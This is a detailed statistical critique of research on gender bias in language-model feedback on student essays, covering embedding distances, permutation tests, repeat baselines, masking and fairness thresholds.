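Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, with p-values below 0.001 and effects that are small to medium by convention. Changing female words to male ones had no such effect in any of them. (The −0.0013 is probably a misprint for about −0.0003.)

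When the gender cues were explicit, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B gave John and Emily significantly different feedback, and the feedback to each also differed significantly from the feedback to Alex. The other three models showed no significant difference in any of these comparisons.

Du and colleagues conclude that gender bias is "deeply embedded within model parameters" and that everyday student writing can activate it. They suggest that the DeepSeek models and Gemini may have safeguards that filter out stated gender but miss gendered words in an essay. They connect the one-sided result of the first experiment with earlier reports of asymmetric bias, including a tendency of language models to keep masculine forms when a prompt combines a male-stereotyped job with female pronouns. But that tendency seems to imply the opposite result, because a model that keeps masculine forms should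 change its feedback less when "he" becomes "she".

*Marked Pedagogies* also supports the finding on explicit cues, though it compared the words in the feedback instead of embeddings. It gave four models 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE with varying descriptions of the student, including gender, race, learning needs and motivation. The wording of the feedback shifted in line with stereotypes even when the essay was identical. The news report *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) illustrates the gender contrast with a girl who is told "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" and a boy who is asked for more evidence.

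### What the feedback said

To find out what explained the distances, Du and colleagues plotted the feedback with t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Feedback on the male originals clustered separately from feedback on their female versions, but feedback on the female originals overlapped with feedback on their male versions.

They then chose texts to read from the clusters that had separated, including the most deviant ones, and two researchers interpreted them independently. For word counts, they extracted 50 samples and present the results for two models that had responded to both kinds of cue, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. This is a sensible way to find out what a large distance looks like in words, but a poor way to estimate how common a difference is, because texts picked for standing apart will differ more than texts picked at random.

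The researchers found that female cues brought more personal and emotional feedback, with more exclamations and questions, while male cues brought more abstract and explanatory feedback. GPT-4o mini told "Emily" that she had "a nice voice which is a real asset!" and told "John" that he had "tackled an interesting topic". They also found that advice to John left him more choice, as in "You could have used…", while advice to Emily was more often an instruction, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". If feedback in general follows this pattern, it is much closer to what people mean by bias than any embedding distance is, because it shows which way the treatment differs and could plausibly harm the student.

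The word counts support it only weakly. Llama's feedback contained 7.95 academic words per 100 on the male originals and 7.7 on the female versions. Its average concreteness, a score based on people's ratings of individual words, was 2.338 and 2.349 respectively. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, autonomy-supportive wording such as "you could explore" came to 28 per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily, a gap of about 3%.

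The neutral prompt, which used the name Alex, produced the least autonomy-supportive wording, with a figure of 25.5. If a female name made the feedback less supportive of autonomy, Emily's figure should have been lower than Alex's, not higher. GPT-4o mini used less controlling language with John than with the other two, which fits the researchers' reading better. But they report no significance tests for these counts, and differences this small could easily come from which 50 texts they drew.

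One large difference is in how often Llama used "you" and similar words, which was 8.54 times per 100 words in feedback on the male originals and 15.78 times on the female versions. The second figure is hard to believe, because it means that about one word in six was a form of "you". A rate of 28 autonomy-supportive expressions per 100 words is just as hard to believe, because the typical expression is several words long. The units may be wrong, in which case the ratios could still be informative.

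### The chatbot never sees the direction of a swap

"Male to female" describes how the researchers edited an essay. The chatbot receives only the edited essay, and nothing in it shows whether the student or a program chose the word "she". The distance between the two pieces of feedback is also the same whichever version came first.

The two columns of the table come from different essays with different edits, and any asymmetry between them must come from those differences. The table therefore cannot show that chatbots react more strongly when a man in an essay is changed to a woman than when the reverse change is made.

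The essays could well differ. *Content vs. Form* (2026), which uses the same PERSUADE corpus to study gaps in writing scores, reports that 10.4% of its essays are about software that recognises emotions in faces, 9.0% about driverless cars and 8.9% about exploring Venus. The set topic strongly influences which gendered words a student uses and how much they matter. In the Venus essay that Du and colleagues quote, "she" refers to the author of an article the student has read, so there is little reason for feedback to mention her, whereas the gendered words in the essay about the seagoing cowboy refer to the essay's subject.

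Du and colleagues do not report how the topics were divided between the male and female groups. If one group had many essays about cowboys and the other had many about Venus, a chatbot could produce a large shift in the cowboy group and almost none in the Venus group even if it treated men and women the same. Testing for a real asymmetry would require male and female originals matched for topic and number of edits.

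### Which texts did the test compare?

A second difficulty is that the observed and shuffled values are based on different kinds of pairs. Du and colleagues calculate the observed value by measuring the distance between the feedback on each essay before and after the swap, then averaging over all 300 essays. Each shuffle of the pooled texts creates new pairs, nearly all of which join feedback on two different essays.

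They adapted this procedure from Borchers and Shou (2025), *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, which tested whether chatbots tailor their help to the student. Borchers and Shou took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with tutoring software and a parent's help. They asked three language models what the parent should say next, then asked again with one piece of information removed, such as the student's mistakes or the hints already shown. They did this for five pieces of information, which gave 1,350 responses in total, and embedded the responses with text-embedding-3-large. Their published algorithm computes distances row by row, shuffles, and computes them again.

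As described, this test is very hard to pass, because removing a hint has to change the chatbot's advice more than switching to another student with another equation would. Only one of the fifteen comparisons was significant, with Llama3-70B's advice changing when the student's mistakes were missing. In twelve of the fifteen, the responses were closer together than after shuffling. Borchers and Shou conclude that the models adapt very little, but a chatbot could adapt well to every mistake and still fail a test like this.

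In the essay study, the literal reading is absurd because it would mean that changing "he" to "she" in an essay moved the feedback further than replacing the essay with another student's, often on another topic. All six models would have to behave this way, but only for male originals.

The repeat baseline is just as hard to explain. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same 300 unaltered essays, the average distance was 0.1610, against 0.1612 after shuffling. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 0.1590 and 0.1591. Two comments on the same essay should resemble each other much more than a comment on an essay about Venus resembles one on an essay about cars.

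The p-values are evidence against a mix-up in the order of the files, which could produce that result because comparing feedback on essay 1 with feedback on essay 7 is no different from shuffling. GPT-5 mini's difference of 0.0002 had a p-value of 0.036. If the shuffled results follow a bell-shaped distribution, that difference lies about 2.1 standard deviations from their average, so their standard deviation must have been roughly 0.0001.

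Averages of 300 distances would vary much more. For GPT-5 mini's male-to-female swap, a difference of 0.0094 had a d of 0.257, which suggests that individual distances have a standard deviation of about 0.0094/0.257, or 0.037. The average of 300 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.037/√300, or 0.002, which is about twenty times too large. This rough estimate is probably somewhat high, because every text appears exactly once in each shuffle, so a text far from all the others adds about the same amount every time. But that could hardly remove 95% of the variation when the essays cover such different topics.

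The program may have averaged the distances between every text in one group and every text in the other, which would explain both puzzles. Two groups of 300 texts make 90,000 such pairs. Suppose a chatbot's comments on two essays have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it repeats them exactly when asked again. The cosine distance between matching comments is 0, but the four possible pairs across the two groups have distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Using the same essays in both groups therefore has little effect on an average over all pairs.

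This is an inference from the published tables, and it contradicts the formula in the paper. Du and colleagues have released their code, so reading it would show which average the program computes.

### An average over all pairs measures a shift between centroids

The average over all pairs has a simple geometric meaning. Let x̄ be the centroid of the feedback on the original essays and ȳ the centroid of the feedback on the swapped ones. The cosine distance between two vectors of length 1 is one minus their dot product, and the average of all the dot products between the groups is the dot product of the centroids. So

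average distance over all pairs = 1 − x̄·ȳ

Now let m be the midpoint of the two centroids and s = x̄ − ȳ the shift between them. Then x̄ = m + s/2 and ȳ = m − s/2, and multiplying these out gives

average distance over all pairs = 1 − |m|² + |s|²/4

With groups of equal size, m is the average of all 600 texts, so shuffling cannot change it. The only part that changes is |s|²/4. Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed value therefore leaves

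observed − shuffled = (|s|² − average of |s|² after shuffling) / 4

Two random halves of the same pool have nearly the same centroid, so the shuffled term is small. For two groups of n texts, it contributes (1 − |m|²)/(2n − 1), which is about 0.161/599, or 0.0003, for GPT-5 mini. Without this term, the reported difference is a quarter of the squared distance between the centroids. A difference of 0.0094 therefore gives a distance of |s| = √(4 × 0.0094), or about 0.19. The distance is between 0.17 and 0.21 for all six models.

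Averaging over all pairs also detects only shifts that go in the same direction across many essays. If half of the essays received warmer feedback after the swap and half received colder feedback, every matching pair would move apart but the centroids would stay where they were. This is arguably an advantage for a study of systematic bias, although we still can't tell from the result what the direction represents.

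The formula also sets a lower limit on the reported difference, which can be checked against the published numbers. The length of the shift s cannot be negative, so the difference cannot fall below minus the shuffled term. Using the average distances from the repeat baseline, this limit rounds to −0.0003 for all six models. Apart from the probable misprint, the female-to-male differences lie between −0.0001 and −0.0003, as the formula requires. If the distances had been measured between matching texts, the differences would have had no such limit and should have fallen far below it.

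The explicit experiment had 600 texts in each group, which roughly halves the limit, to between −0.0001 and −0.0002 depending on the model. All nine non-significant differences are −0.0001 or −0.0002. Eight of them fit the formula closely, and the other, for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, is slightly below the limit the formula gives if average distances were the same as in the baseline.

### What the null results can rule out

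On this reading, the female-to-male swaps had almost no effect. The remaining shift between centroids is at most about 0.03 in any model with a usable figure, compared with at least 0.17 for the male-to-female swaps.

The differences are slightly negative because both groups contain feedback on the same essays, so their topics balance exactly. Two random groups might have, say, 30 cowboy essays in one and 40 in the other, so the real groups start out closer together than shuffled ones. The p-values of 0.06 in these comparisons, and the two Euclidean p-values just below 0.05, don't suggest gender bias, because the feedback was closer together than expected.

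This also makes the test less sensitive than it looks, because a real shift has to offset the effect of the balanced topics before the difference becomes positive. With GPT-5 mini's figures, a shift between centroids would have to reach about 0.04 to be significant, so the test could miss smaller effects of gender. Shuffling only within each essay would keep the topics balanced in every shuffle, which would help with an average over all pairs. It would not help with matching distances, as Du and colleagues point out, because swapping the labels of two texts leaves the distance between them unchanged.

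Du and colleagues describe the baseline's effect sizes in the text as below 0.02, but their table gives d as −2.28 for GPT-5 mini and −1.81 for GPT-4o mini. Borchers and Shou define d differently from the usual Cohen's d, dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled averages, and note that a value of about 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. Dividing GPT-5 mini's −0.0002 by roughly 0.0001 gives about −2, close to the figure in the table. Dividing it by the spread of individual distances, 0.037, gives −0.005, which would fit the text.

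The baseline table therefore seems to use a different definition of d from the main results, and a d of −2.28 does not indicate a huge effect. The d values in the female-to-male comparisons are also odd, because four of the six are positive though all six differences are negative. Their calculation must have used something other than the reported differences.

The p-values show signs of a second inconsistency. Du and colleagues describe a two-sided test, which counts shuffled results that are unusual in either direction. In the explicit experiment, the models that showed no effect have p-values of around 0.9 for differences close to the lowest possible value. A two-sided test should give much smaller p-values there, while a one-sided test like Borchers and Shou's would give large ones. This doesn't affect the strongest results, which are far beyond chance under either test.

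### John, Emily and Alex

The explicit experiment uses the same 600 essays for all three invented students, which avoids the problem of comparing feedback on different essays. But the prompts change the name, the pronoun and the type of school at once, and each condition uses only one name. A difference between John and Emily could therefore come from gender, single-sex schooling or the names themselves. If the feedback addresses the student by name, the name alone will shift the centroid, because it appears in hundreds of texts.

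The shifts between centroids give a way of checking how well one gender direction accounts for the results. If male and female cues moved the feedback in opposite directions along a single line, with the neutral prompt somewhere between them, the distance from John to Emily would equal the distance from John to Alex plus the distance from Alex to Emily. The published differences imply these distances:

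| Language model | John to Emily | John to Alex | Emily to Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In all three models, the centroids form a triangle with nearly equal sides. For GPT-4o mini, the neutral centroid lies about 0.20 from the line between the other two. Each prompt seems to have moved the feedback in a different direction, as we would expect if names or school types account for much of the shift. Gender may still contribute to the distance between the John and Emily centroids, but we can't tell how much from that distance.

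In both OpenAI models, the neutral feedback is closer to John's than to Emily's, which fits the researchers' impression that neutral feedback resembled the male version in structure. In Llama, it is closer to Emily's.

For the DeepSeek models and Gemini, the implied shift is below 0.02, which is remarkably small given that the prompt includes a student's name and school. Safeguards against gender bias could explain this, but the models may also have written feedback that doesn't mention the student. Or the background information may have had little influence for technical reasons, such as where it appeared in the prompt. An easy first step would be to check how often the names John, Emily and Alex occur in the feedback.

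### Why six models might shift alike

With explicit cues, three models shifted by 0.17 to 0.34 and the other three hardly shifted at all. After the male-to-female swap, all six shifted by 0.17 to 0.21. The models come from four developers and range from a small open model to one of Google's largest at the time, so their shifts would probably vary more if they reflected what each model had learned about men and women. The similarity is easier to explain if the essays caused the shift, because all six models received the same ones.

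A shift of 0.19 is also large for an edit to fewer than one word in a hundred. With GPT-5 mini, a typical piece of feedback lies about 0.40 from the average of all the feedback, so the swap moved the whole group by almost half that distance. Repeating the prompt unchanged moved the group by about 0.02.

A handful of unusual essays could not have shifted the centroid by 0.19. The typical Euclidean distance between two pieces of GPT-5 mini's feedback is about 0.57. Even if every affected text had moved that far in the same direction, a third of the texts would have had to move to produce the shift. The essays about seagoing cowgirls could therefore explain the result only if they made up a large part of the male group.

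So the change must have been widespread in the male group and nearly absent in the female group. Gender alone does not easily explain this difference, because a chatbot that generally writes differently about "she" than about "he" should do so in both groups of essays. Feedback that repeats the swapped words would contribute to the shift, but this effect should also appear in both groups, unless gendered words were far more central to the male essays.

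The edited copies of the male essays may also differ from the originals by accident. If the researchers corrected students' mistakes while checking the replacements by hand, or if the editing program changed the layout, all six chatbots would have had different material to comment on. The published examples count against accidental corrections, since the edited cowboy essay still says "she want to be one" and the misspelling "clothees" survives the swap in the female group. Comparing all 300 male originals with their edited versions, word by word, would show whether anything besides gender had changed.

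## What else moves the distance: chance, wording, thresholds and the choice of embedding

Even if two prompts differed only in gender, the chatbot's feedback would differ for reasons unrelated to how it treats boys and girls. Its wording is partly random, and tiny edits to a prompt can change the answer whether or not they concern gender. The apparent size of the difference also depends on the task, the embedding model and the researcher's cut-off.

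### Running the same prompt again

A chatbot writes by drawing one token after another at random, and settings such as temperature control how often it picks an unlikely one. Two answers to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and the distance between them is the repeat baseline. A teacher could measure this baseline for one essay by requesting feedback 20 times with the same prompt, embedding the 20 texts and averaging the distances between all 190 pairs. A gender swap has a detectable effect only if feedback on the two versions is further apart than this average. Repeating each prompt once, as Du and colleagues did, can give an average for a whole set of essays, but it takes many repeats to tell whether the feedback on one essay has changed.

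*FairPair* (2024) accounts for random variation by scaling the difference between texts about John and Jane by how much a model's texts vary from one run to the next. Larger models such as LLaMA and InstructGPT had smaller unscaled differences than the smaller models, but their texts also varied less between runs, so their scaled scores were higher. The difference was significantly larger than random variation in every model except GPT-2. The scaled score measures the gender effect relative to random variation, but readers encounter the unscaled difference, so a model can do worse on the scaled score while treating John and Jane more alike.

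### Perturbation analysis, step by step

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, turned the repeat baseline into a significance test for any change to a prompt. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis because it compares two sets of answers rather than two single answers. Their revised method, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), has four steps.

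1. Sample the answers. Run the original prompt k times and the changed prompt k times.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Embed them all and compute the cosine similarity between every two answers to the original prompt, which gives the repeat baseline. Then do the same for every pair that joins an answer to the original prompt with an answer to the changed one. If k is 20, there are 190 similarities of the first kind and 400 of the second.
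3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical and grows, up to a fixed maximum, as they separate. They call the result ω and treat it as the effect size.
4. Shuffle. Pool the 40 answers, split them at random into two groups of 20 and recompute ω, many times over. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

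The 2024 version described shuffling the similarities instead of the answers. This is a mistake because the similarities are not independent. If one of the 20 original answers is odd, it lowers 39 of the 590 similarities, so a test that treats all 590 as independent will tend to produce p-values that are too small.

A small p-value means that the two prompts lead to detectably different sets of answers, as represented by this embedding model. The difference may still be small or harmless, and the answers may not have moved in a consistent direction, since ω also rises when they become more varied around the same average. A large p-value means only that the test detected no shift in the similarities. The embedding may not capture a real difference, or k may be too small to detect it. The method also assumes that pairs of texts people would judge equally similar are equally far apart as vectors,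 which is only roughly true of real embedding models.

The baseline comes only from the original prompt, but in a gender comparison either the "he" essay or the "she" essay could be the original, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same comment on the "he" essay, but on the "she" essay gives that comment half the time and a second, unrelated comment the other half. With the "he" essay as the original, all the baseline pairs match but only half of the cross pairs do, so ω is large. With the "she" essay as the original and 20 comments on each essay, 90 of the 190 baseline pairs match (47%) and 200 of the 400 cross pairs do (50%), so the test would probably find no difference. It is therefore worth running the test in both directions.

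Rauba and colleagues tested the method on nine language models by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles to change them. GPT-4's results matched this fairly well. None of the medical roles had a significant effect. Of the other four, the comedian and a reviewer for an AI conference did, but a child and a robot from the future did not. The ω was 0.28 for the reviewer and 0.22 for the doctor, whose effect was not significant, so a value well above zero can arise by chance alone.

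The smaller models' results were less consistent. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for the doctor, the nurse and the medical practitioner, but not for the comedian. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. Some of the significant results are probably due to chance, but 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, where chance alone should produce only three or four.

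The same problem would be worse for the teacher, because testing 600 essays separately at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 30 significant results by chance. The standard correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. With 5,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, so no essay could pass.

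Long prompts make changes harder to detect. When the researchers lengthened the prompt to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. A typical student essay with instructions is perhaps 500 tokens long, and changing three words in it is a much weaker intervention than telling the chatbot to be a comedian. A null result for a single essay would therefore be weak evidence that gender made no difference.

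One way to check the test's sensitivity is to include changes that ought to matter. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on preventing heart disease and altered either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as diabetes or cholesterol. A good model's advice should change only when a relevant detail does. Phi-3 did best when the allowed false-alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. A teacher could similarly add a real flaw to an essay and measure how far the feedback moves.

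### Comparing gender with harmless rewordings

With enough repeats, a significance test will detect changes that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, calling him "RA Fisher" in one question and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. After 168,700 answers to each, the model had answered yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them, and the p-value was practically zero. (The paper gives the second question in two wordings, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the whole cause.)

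If two full stops in a prompt change a chatbot's answers, the word "she" probably will too, and the repeat baseline cannot separate general sensitivity to wording from sensitivity to gender. In September 2025 Acharyya and colleagues proposed a stricter null hypothesis. They test whether the changed prompt produces answers unlike those of every harmless rewording, rather than whether two prompts produce the same answers.

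The user first lists rewordings that should make no difference. The procedure draws m of them at random, runs each one r times and records p̂ⱼ, the share of yes answers to rewording j. It does the same for the changed prompt, whose share is p̂′, and looks for the rewording that comes closest:

T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

The test rejects the null hypothesis if even the closest rewording is further away than a cut-off ε. The method chooses ε, the number of rewordings and the number of answers to each to make the best use of a fixed number of prompts. In one run with 5 million prompts, it used 26 rewordings, 192,307 answers to each, and a cut-off of 0.085.

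For the Fisher question, the researchers combined different forms of his name with options such as "was a" or "worked as a" and "statistician" or "biostatistician", which gave 72 versions. With these versions as the null, adding the dots no longer caused the unwanted rejections. The test still detected a change from "statistician" to "geneticist" when the budget was large enough, and it detected a change to "eugenicist" more readily.

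The test is far from usable on essay feedback. It works only for yes-or-no answers, although Acharyya and colleagues define the general problem for embedded text. The experiment used about 24 million prompts, which took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost about $200. The guarantees also assume that the yes rates of harmless rewordings are spread evenly over their range, which was not the case in the Fisher experiment.

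Someone also has to decide which rewordings are harmless. "Biostatistician" is arguably a different job from "statistician". Each doubtful rewording added to the list makes the test less strict, and a long enough list could make almost any difference count as harmless, including a gender effect.

### An invented example with three distances

The numbers in this example are invented. A teacher collects 20 comments on each of three versions of an essay: the original about a boy, a version with a few synonyms such as "large" for "big", and a version about a girl. The average cosine distances are:

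- 0.160 between comments on the same version, whichever version it is;
- 0.178 between comments on the original and on the version with synonyms;
- 0.180 between comments on the original and on the version about a girl.

Most of the 0.180 distance can't be attributed to gender, because 0.160 of it appears even when nothing changes. The gender swap adds 0.020, and replacing a few words with synonyms adds almost as much.

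For vectors of length 1, the added amount has a simple meaning. If s is the shift between the centroids of two sets of comments, then on average

distance between the sets − distance within them = |s|²/2

where the distance within them is the average for the two sets. (The corresponding figure in the essay study was a quarter, because shuffling mixes the two sets together.) The gender swap therefore moved the centroid by √0.040, or 0.20, and the synonyms moved it by √0.036, or 0.19.

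Subtracting 0.018 from 0.020 doesn't give the effect of gender, because the two shifts can point in different directions. The synonyms might have prompted remarks about vocabulary, and the gender swap might have made the comments warmer. Over hundreds of essays, shifts from assorted rewordings would also tend to cancel, while a warmer tone towards girls would not. So the comparison with synonyms shows that this chatbot is sensitive to small edits in general and that the distance is poor evidence of anything special about gender, but the effect of gender could still be harmful.

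### Open-ended tasks

The repeat baseline varies by task because some prompts allow a much wider range of responses than others. Bouchard measured counterfactual cosine similarity, the average similarity between the outputs for gender-swapped prompts, on five kinds of prompt. Each model produced about 25,000 responses to each kind. The table also gives the sentiment gap, which compares how positive the two sets of outputs are, as scored by a separate classifier. A gap of zero means the two distributions of sentiment scores are the same.

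| Prompts | GPT-4o: cosine similarity | GPT-4o: sentiment gap | GPT-4o mini: cosine similarity | GPT-4o mini: sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a dialogue | 0.904 | 0.009 | 0.911 | 0.002 |
| Agree or disagree with a stereotype | 0.650 | 0.043 | 0.647 | 0.137 |
| Continue a non-toxic phrase | 0.639 | 0.019 | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| Continue a phrase likely to turn toxic | 0.614 | 0.025 | 0.696 | 0.017 |
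| Complete an open-ended sentence | 0.568 | 0.000 | 0.550 | 0.003 |

Dialogue summaries had the highest similarity in all five models tested, between 0.891 and 0.911, while open-ended sentences had values between 0.510 and 0.568. Bouchard takes these low values as a sign that models respond "systematically" differently to different groups.

A simpler explanation is that open-ended prompts allow more varied content than summaries do. Two summaries of the same conversation have to mention the same people and events, but a model could complete open-ended prompts such as "The man dreams of being a…" and "My best friend, a woman, is…" in thousands of ways. If it writes about an astronaut the first time and a chef the second, the similarity will be low even when both sentences are about a man.

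Neither the paper nor its appendices report a repeat baseline, which is the similarity between responses to the same prompt. Bouchard generated 320 responses for each open-ended prompt and at least 25 for every other prompt, so this baseline could be calculated without generating any more. It would show how much of the low similarity has nothing to do with gender.

The sentiment gap cannot replace that comparison. GPT-4o's gap of 0.000 on open-ended sentences is consistent with the outputs differing only by chance, but nearly all of them scored close to the maximum for positive sentiment. Cheerful sentences about male engineers and female nurses would also give a gap of zero. Cosine similarity can miss differences in the sentiment gap. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had almost the same cosine similarity on the stereotype prompts, but the sentiment gap was three times as large in GPT-4o mini.

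Under either explanation, organisations should still test a model on their own prompts instead of trusting a benchmark, as Bouchard concludes. But a similarity of 0.57 on one task and 0.90 on another does not show that the first task carries a greater risk of unfairness.

If a model refuses only one version of a prompt, the distance between the two responses can be large. CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* demonstrates the same software, swapping race instead of gender, and runs each prompt once per group. In one pair, the model apologised and declined to help with one version, but completed the other with "law enforcement officers". The two responses had a cosine similarity of 0.04. A model that refuses prompts about one group more often is treating that group differently, which matters more than most changes of wording. But with one run per version, nobody can tell whether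 the refusal had anything to do with race.

### Repeated gender words and masking

Part of the distance can come from feedback that repeats a gendered word, such as "Cowgirls", or the student's name, even when the comments are equally kind and useful.

Running the prompt again does not correct for words that the feedback repeats from the essay. Comments on the cowboy essay repeat "Cowboys" every time, so the word adds nothing to the distance between them but always adds to their distance from the cowgirl comments. A harmless rewording does not correct for this either, unless it changes a word that the feedback is just as likely to repeat. Du and colleagues write that their permutation test accounts for text quoted in the feedback, because the shuffled groups draw on all the essays. This works for quotations that are equally common in both groups, but "Cowgirls" occurs almost entirely in feedback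 on swapped essays, so its effect on the distance looks exactly like an effect of gender.

The usual remedy is masking, which replaces gendered words in both outputs with the same placeholder before comparing them. Bouchard recommends it for two measures of word overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, and gives the example of "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. These sentences share "then … drove … car to work", which is five of their seven words, so they score 0.71. After masking, all seven words match and the score is 1.

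Bouchard does not recommend masking for cosine similarity. By default, the software masks the outputs only for ROUGE-L and BLEU, and CVS Health's demonstration passes the original text to the embedding model. The cosine similarities in the table above therefore include any effect that "he" and "she" have on the embeddings. That effect could be considerable for the open-ended sentences, since many of the outputs are probably short and a pronoun makes up a larger share of a short text.

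The omission may be because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning rather than exact words. But "he" and "she" differ in meaning, and a good embedding model would reflect that difference.

Masking words before embedding can leave a row of placeholders, which is unlike the text an embedding model learned from, so neutral words such as "they" and "the student" may work better. *FairPair* instead compares text generated from the swapped prompt with text generated from the original prompt and then swapped, so both texts are about the same person. Any word list will also have gaps. The masking function covers gender and race words, according to CVS Health, but a first name such as "Emily" is strictly neither.

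Masking can also hide real bias. If a chatbot praised one student as "a clever girl" and the other as "a clever writer", masking would remove part of the evidence. It seems best to report the distance both with and without masking. If the distance nearly disappears after masking, it came mostly from repeated words, but if it remains, it is more likely to reflect a change in content or tone.

### Turning a similarity into a pass or a fail

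In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) present CAFFE, a framework structured like software testing. The tester chooses a similarity threshold, and any pair of answers that falls below it counts as a "fairness bug".

CAFFE extracts a topic and two social groups from each of 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences. GPT-4o mini then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. To choose a similarity measure, Parziale and colleagues sent 10,858 of these pairs to three language models and scored the answers in three ways. The first was the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings. The second was latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that derives vectors from the tendency of words to occur together. The third described each answer as a mixture of topics.

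With a cut-off of 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed on 75.05% of the pairs under LSA, and on 82.87% of the pairs about gender. Under BERT cosine, it never failed on more than 6.32%. Mistral-7B failed on 88.50% of pairs and Llama-2 on 92.56% under LSA, but both stayed below 10% under BERT cosine. Whether GPT-4o mini appears unfair most of the time or hardly ever therefore depends on which measure is used.

Parziale and colleagues chose LSA because it flagged the most cases. They had no human judgements of which answers were actually unfair, so their experiment could not penalise a measure for false alarms. By their criterion, a measure that gave every pair a similarity of zero would have scored best, because it would have flagged every pair. The same objection applies to their comparison with METAL, an earlier testing tool. CAFFE reported up to 60 percentage points more violations than METAL, but a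 higher rate is an improvement only if the additional cases are real.

The low BERT figure is no more trustworthy, because general language models often place the vectors of even unrelated texts close together. With DeBERTa, two typical unrelated comments from Liu and Shu's Reddit data would pass a similarity cut-off of 0.9, while with mpnet, which spreads texts out much more, even close paraphrases might fail.

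Parziale and colleagues justify 0.9 partly by its sensitivity and partly by a convention in fairness research that deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality are acceptable. The convention makes sense for measures such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, where 0.1 means ten people in every hundred, but a drop of 0.1 in the similarity of two texts has no such fixed meaning.

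The verdict also depends heavily on the cut-off chosen. In a later question-answering test, GPT-4o mini's LSA similarities averaged 0.797 with a standard deviation of 0.130, and 71.30% of pairs fell below 0.9. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about a quarter of pairs would have fallen below 0.7, the cut-off used in the paper's introductory example.

The researchers collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so it is unknown how much chance affected any of these results. Some pairs of prompts also call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men, and an informed answer about gay men would probably mention things that don't apply to straight men.

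Parziale and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list the assumption that similarity can stand in for fairness as a threat to validity, and write that "not all semantic differences indicate fairness bugs", since a model may give varied but appropriate answers. They add that subtle bias may go undetected. They leave the final judgement to a human tester, who would have thousands of pairs to read with failure rates above 70%.

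Bouchard leaves thresholds to the people responsible for each application. A teacher could make the choice less arbitrary by setting the cut-off so that 5% of repeats of the same prompt fail. If 12% of gender-swapped pairs then failed, chance would not explain the additional 7 percentage points. This method would adapt the cut-off to the task and the embedding model, although repeated gender words would still count towards failures unless the teacher masked them.

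### Changing the embedding model or the test

Significance tests do not remove the dependence on the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues repeated their role-playing experiment with four embedding models: OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and three others called Jasper, Stella and Kalm. These are the values of ω for four of the eight roles:

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
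| Doctor | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.07 (p < 0.001) | 0.07 (p < 0.001) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Comedian | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.36 (p < 0.001) | 0.31 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Robot from the future | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.04 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Child | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.48 (p < 0.001) | 0.41 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |

With ada, only three of the eight roles had a significant effect, none of them medical, whereas all eight did with each of the other models. Rauba and colleagues stress that the pattern across roles is stable. The child ranks first with every model, but the order of the other roles varies more. With ada, the robot ranks slightly ahead of the comedian, while with Jasper the comedian's value is nine times the robot's.

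With ada, an ω of 0.24 is indistinguishable from noise, while with Kalm an ω of 0.03 is highly significant. The noise in ω depends on the number of answers and on how one draws the histograms, so a difference this large suggests that one of those may have changed along with the embedding model.

The formula for comparing the two sets of answers also matters. Rauba and colleagues tested five alternatives to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The effect was significant for two of the eight roles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and for three with Euclidean distance, but for all eight, including the doctor, with all three versions of a measure called energy distance. These results seem to differ considerably, although the paper describes the decisions about significance as consistent. Energy distance may be better at detecting small changes, since a chatbot told to act as a doctor could well answer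 a medical question a little differently.

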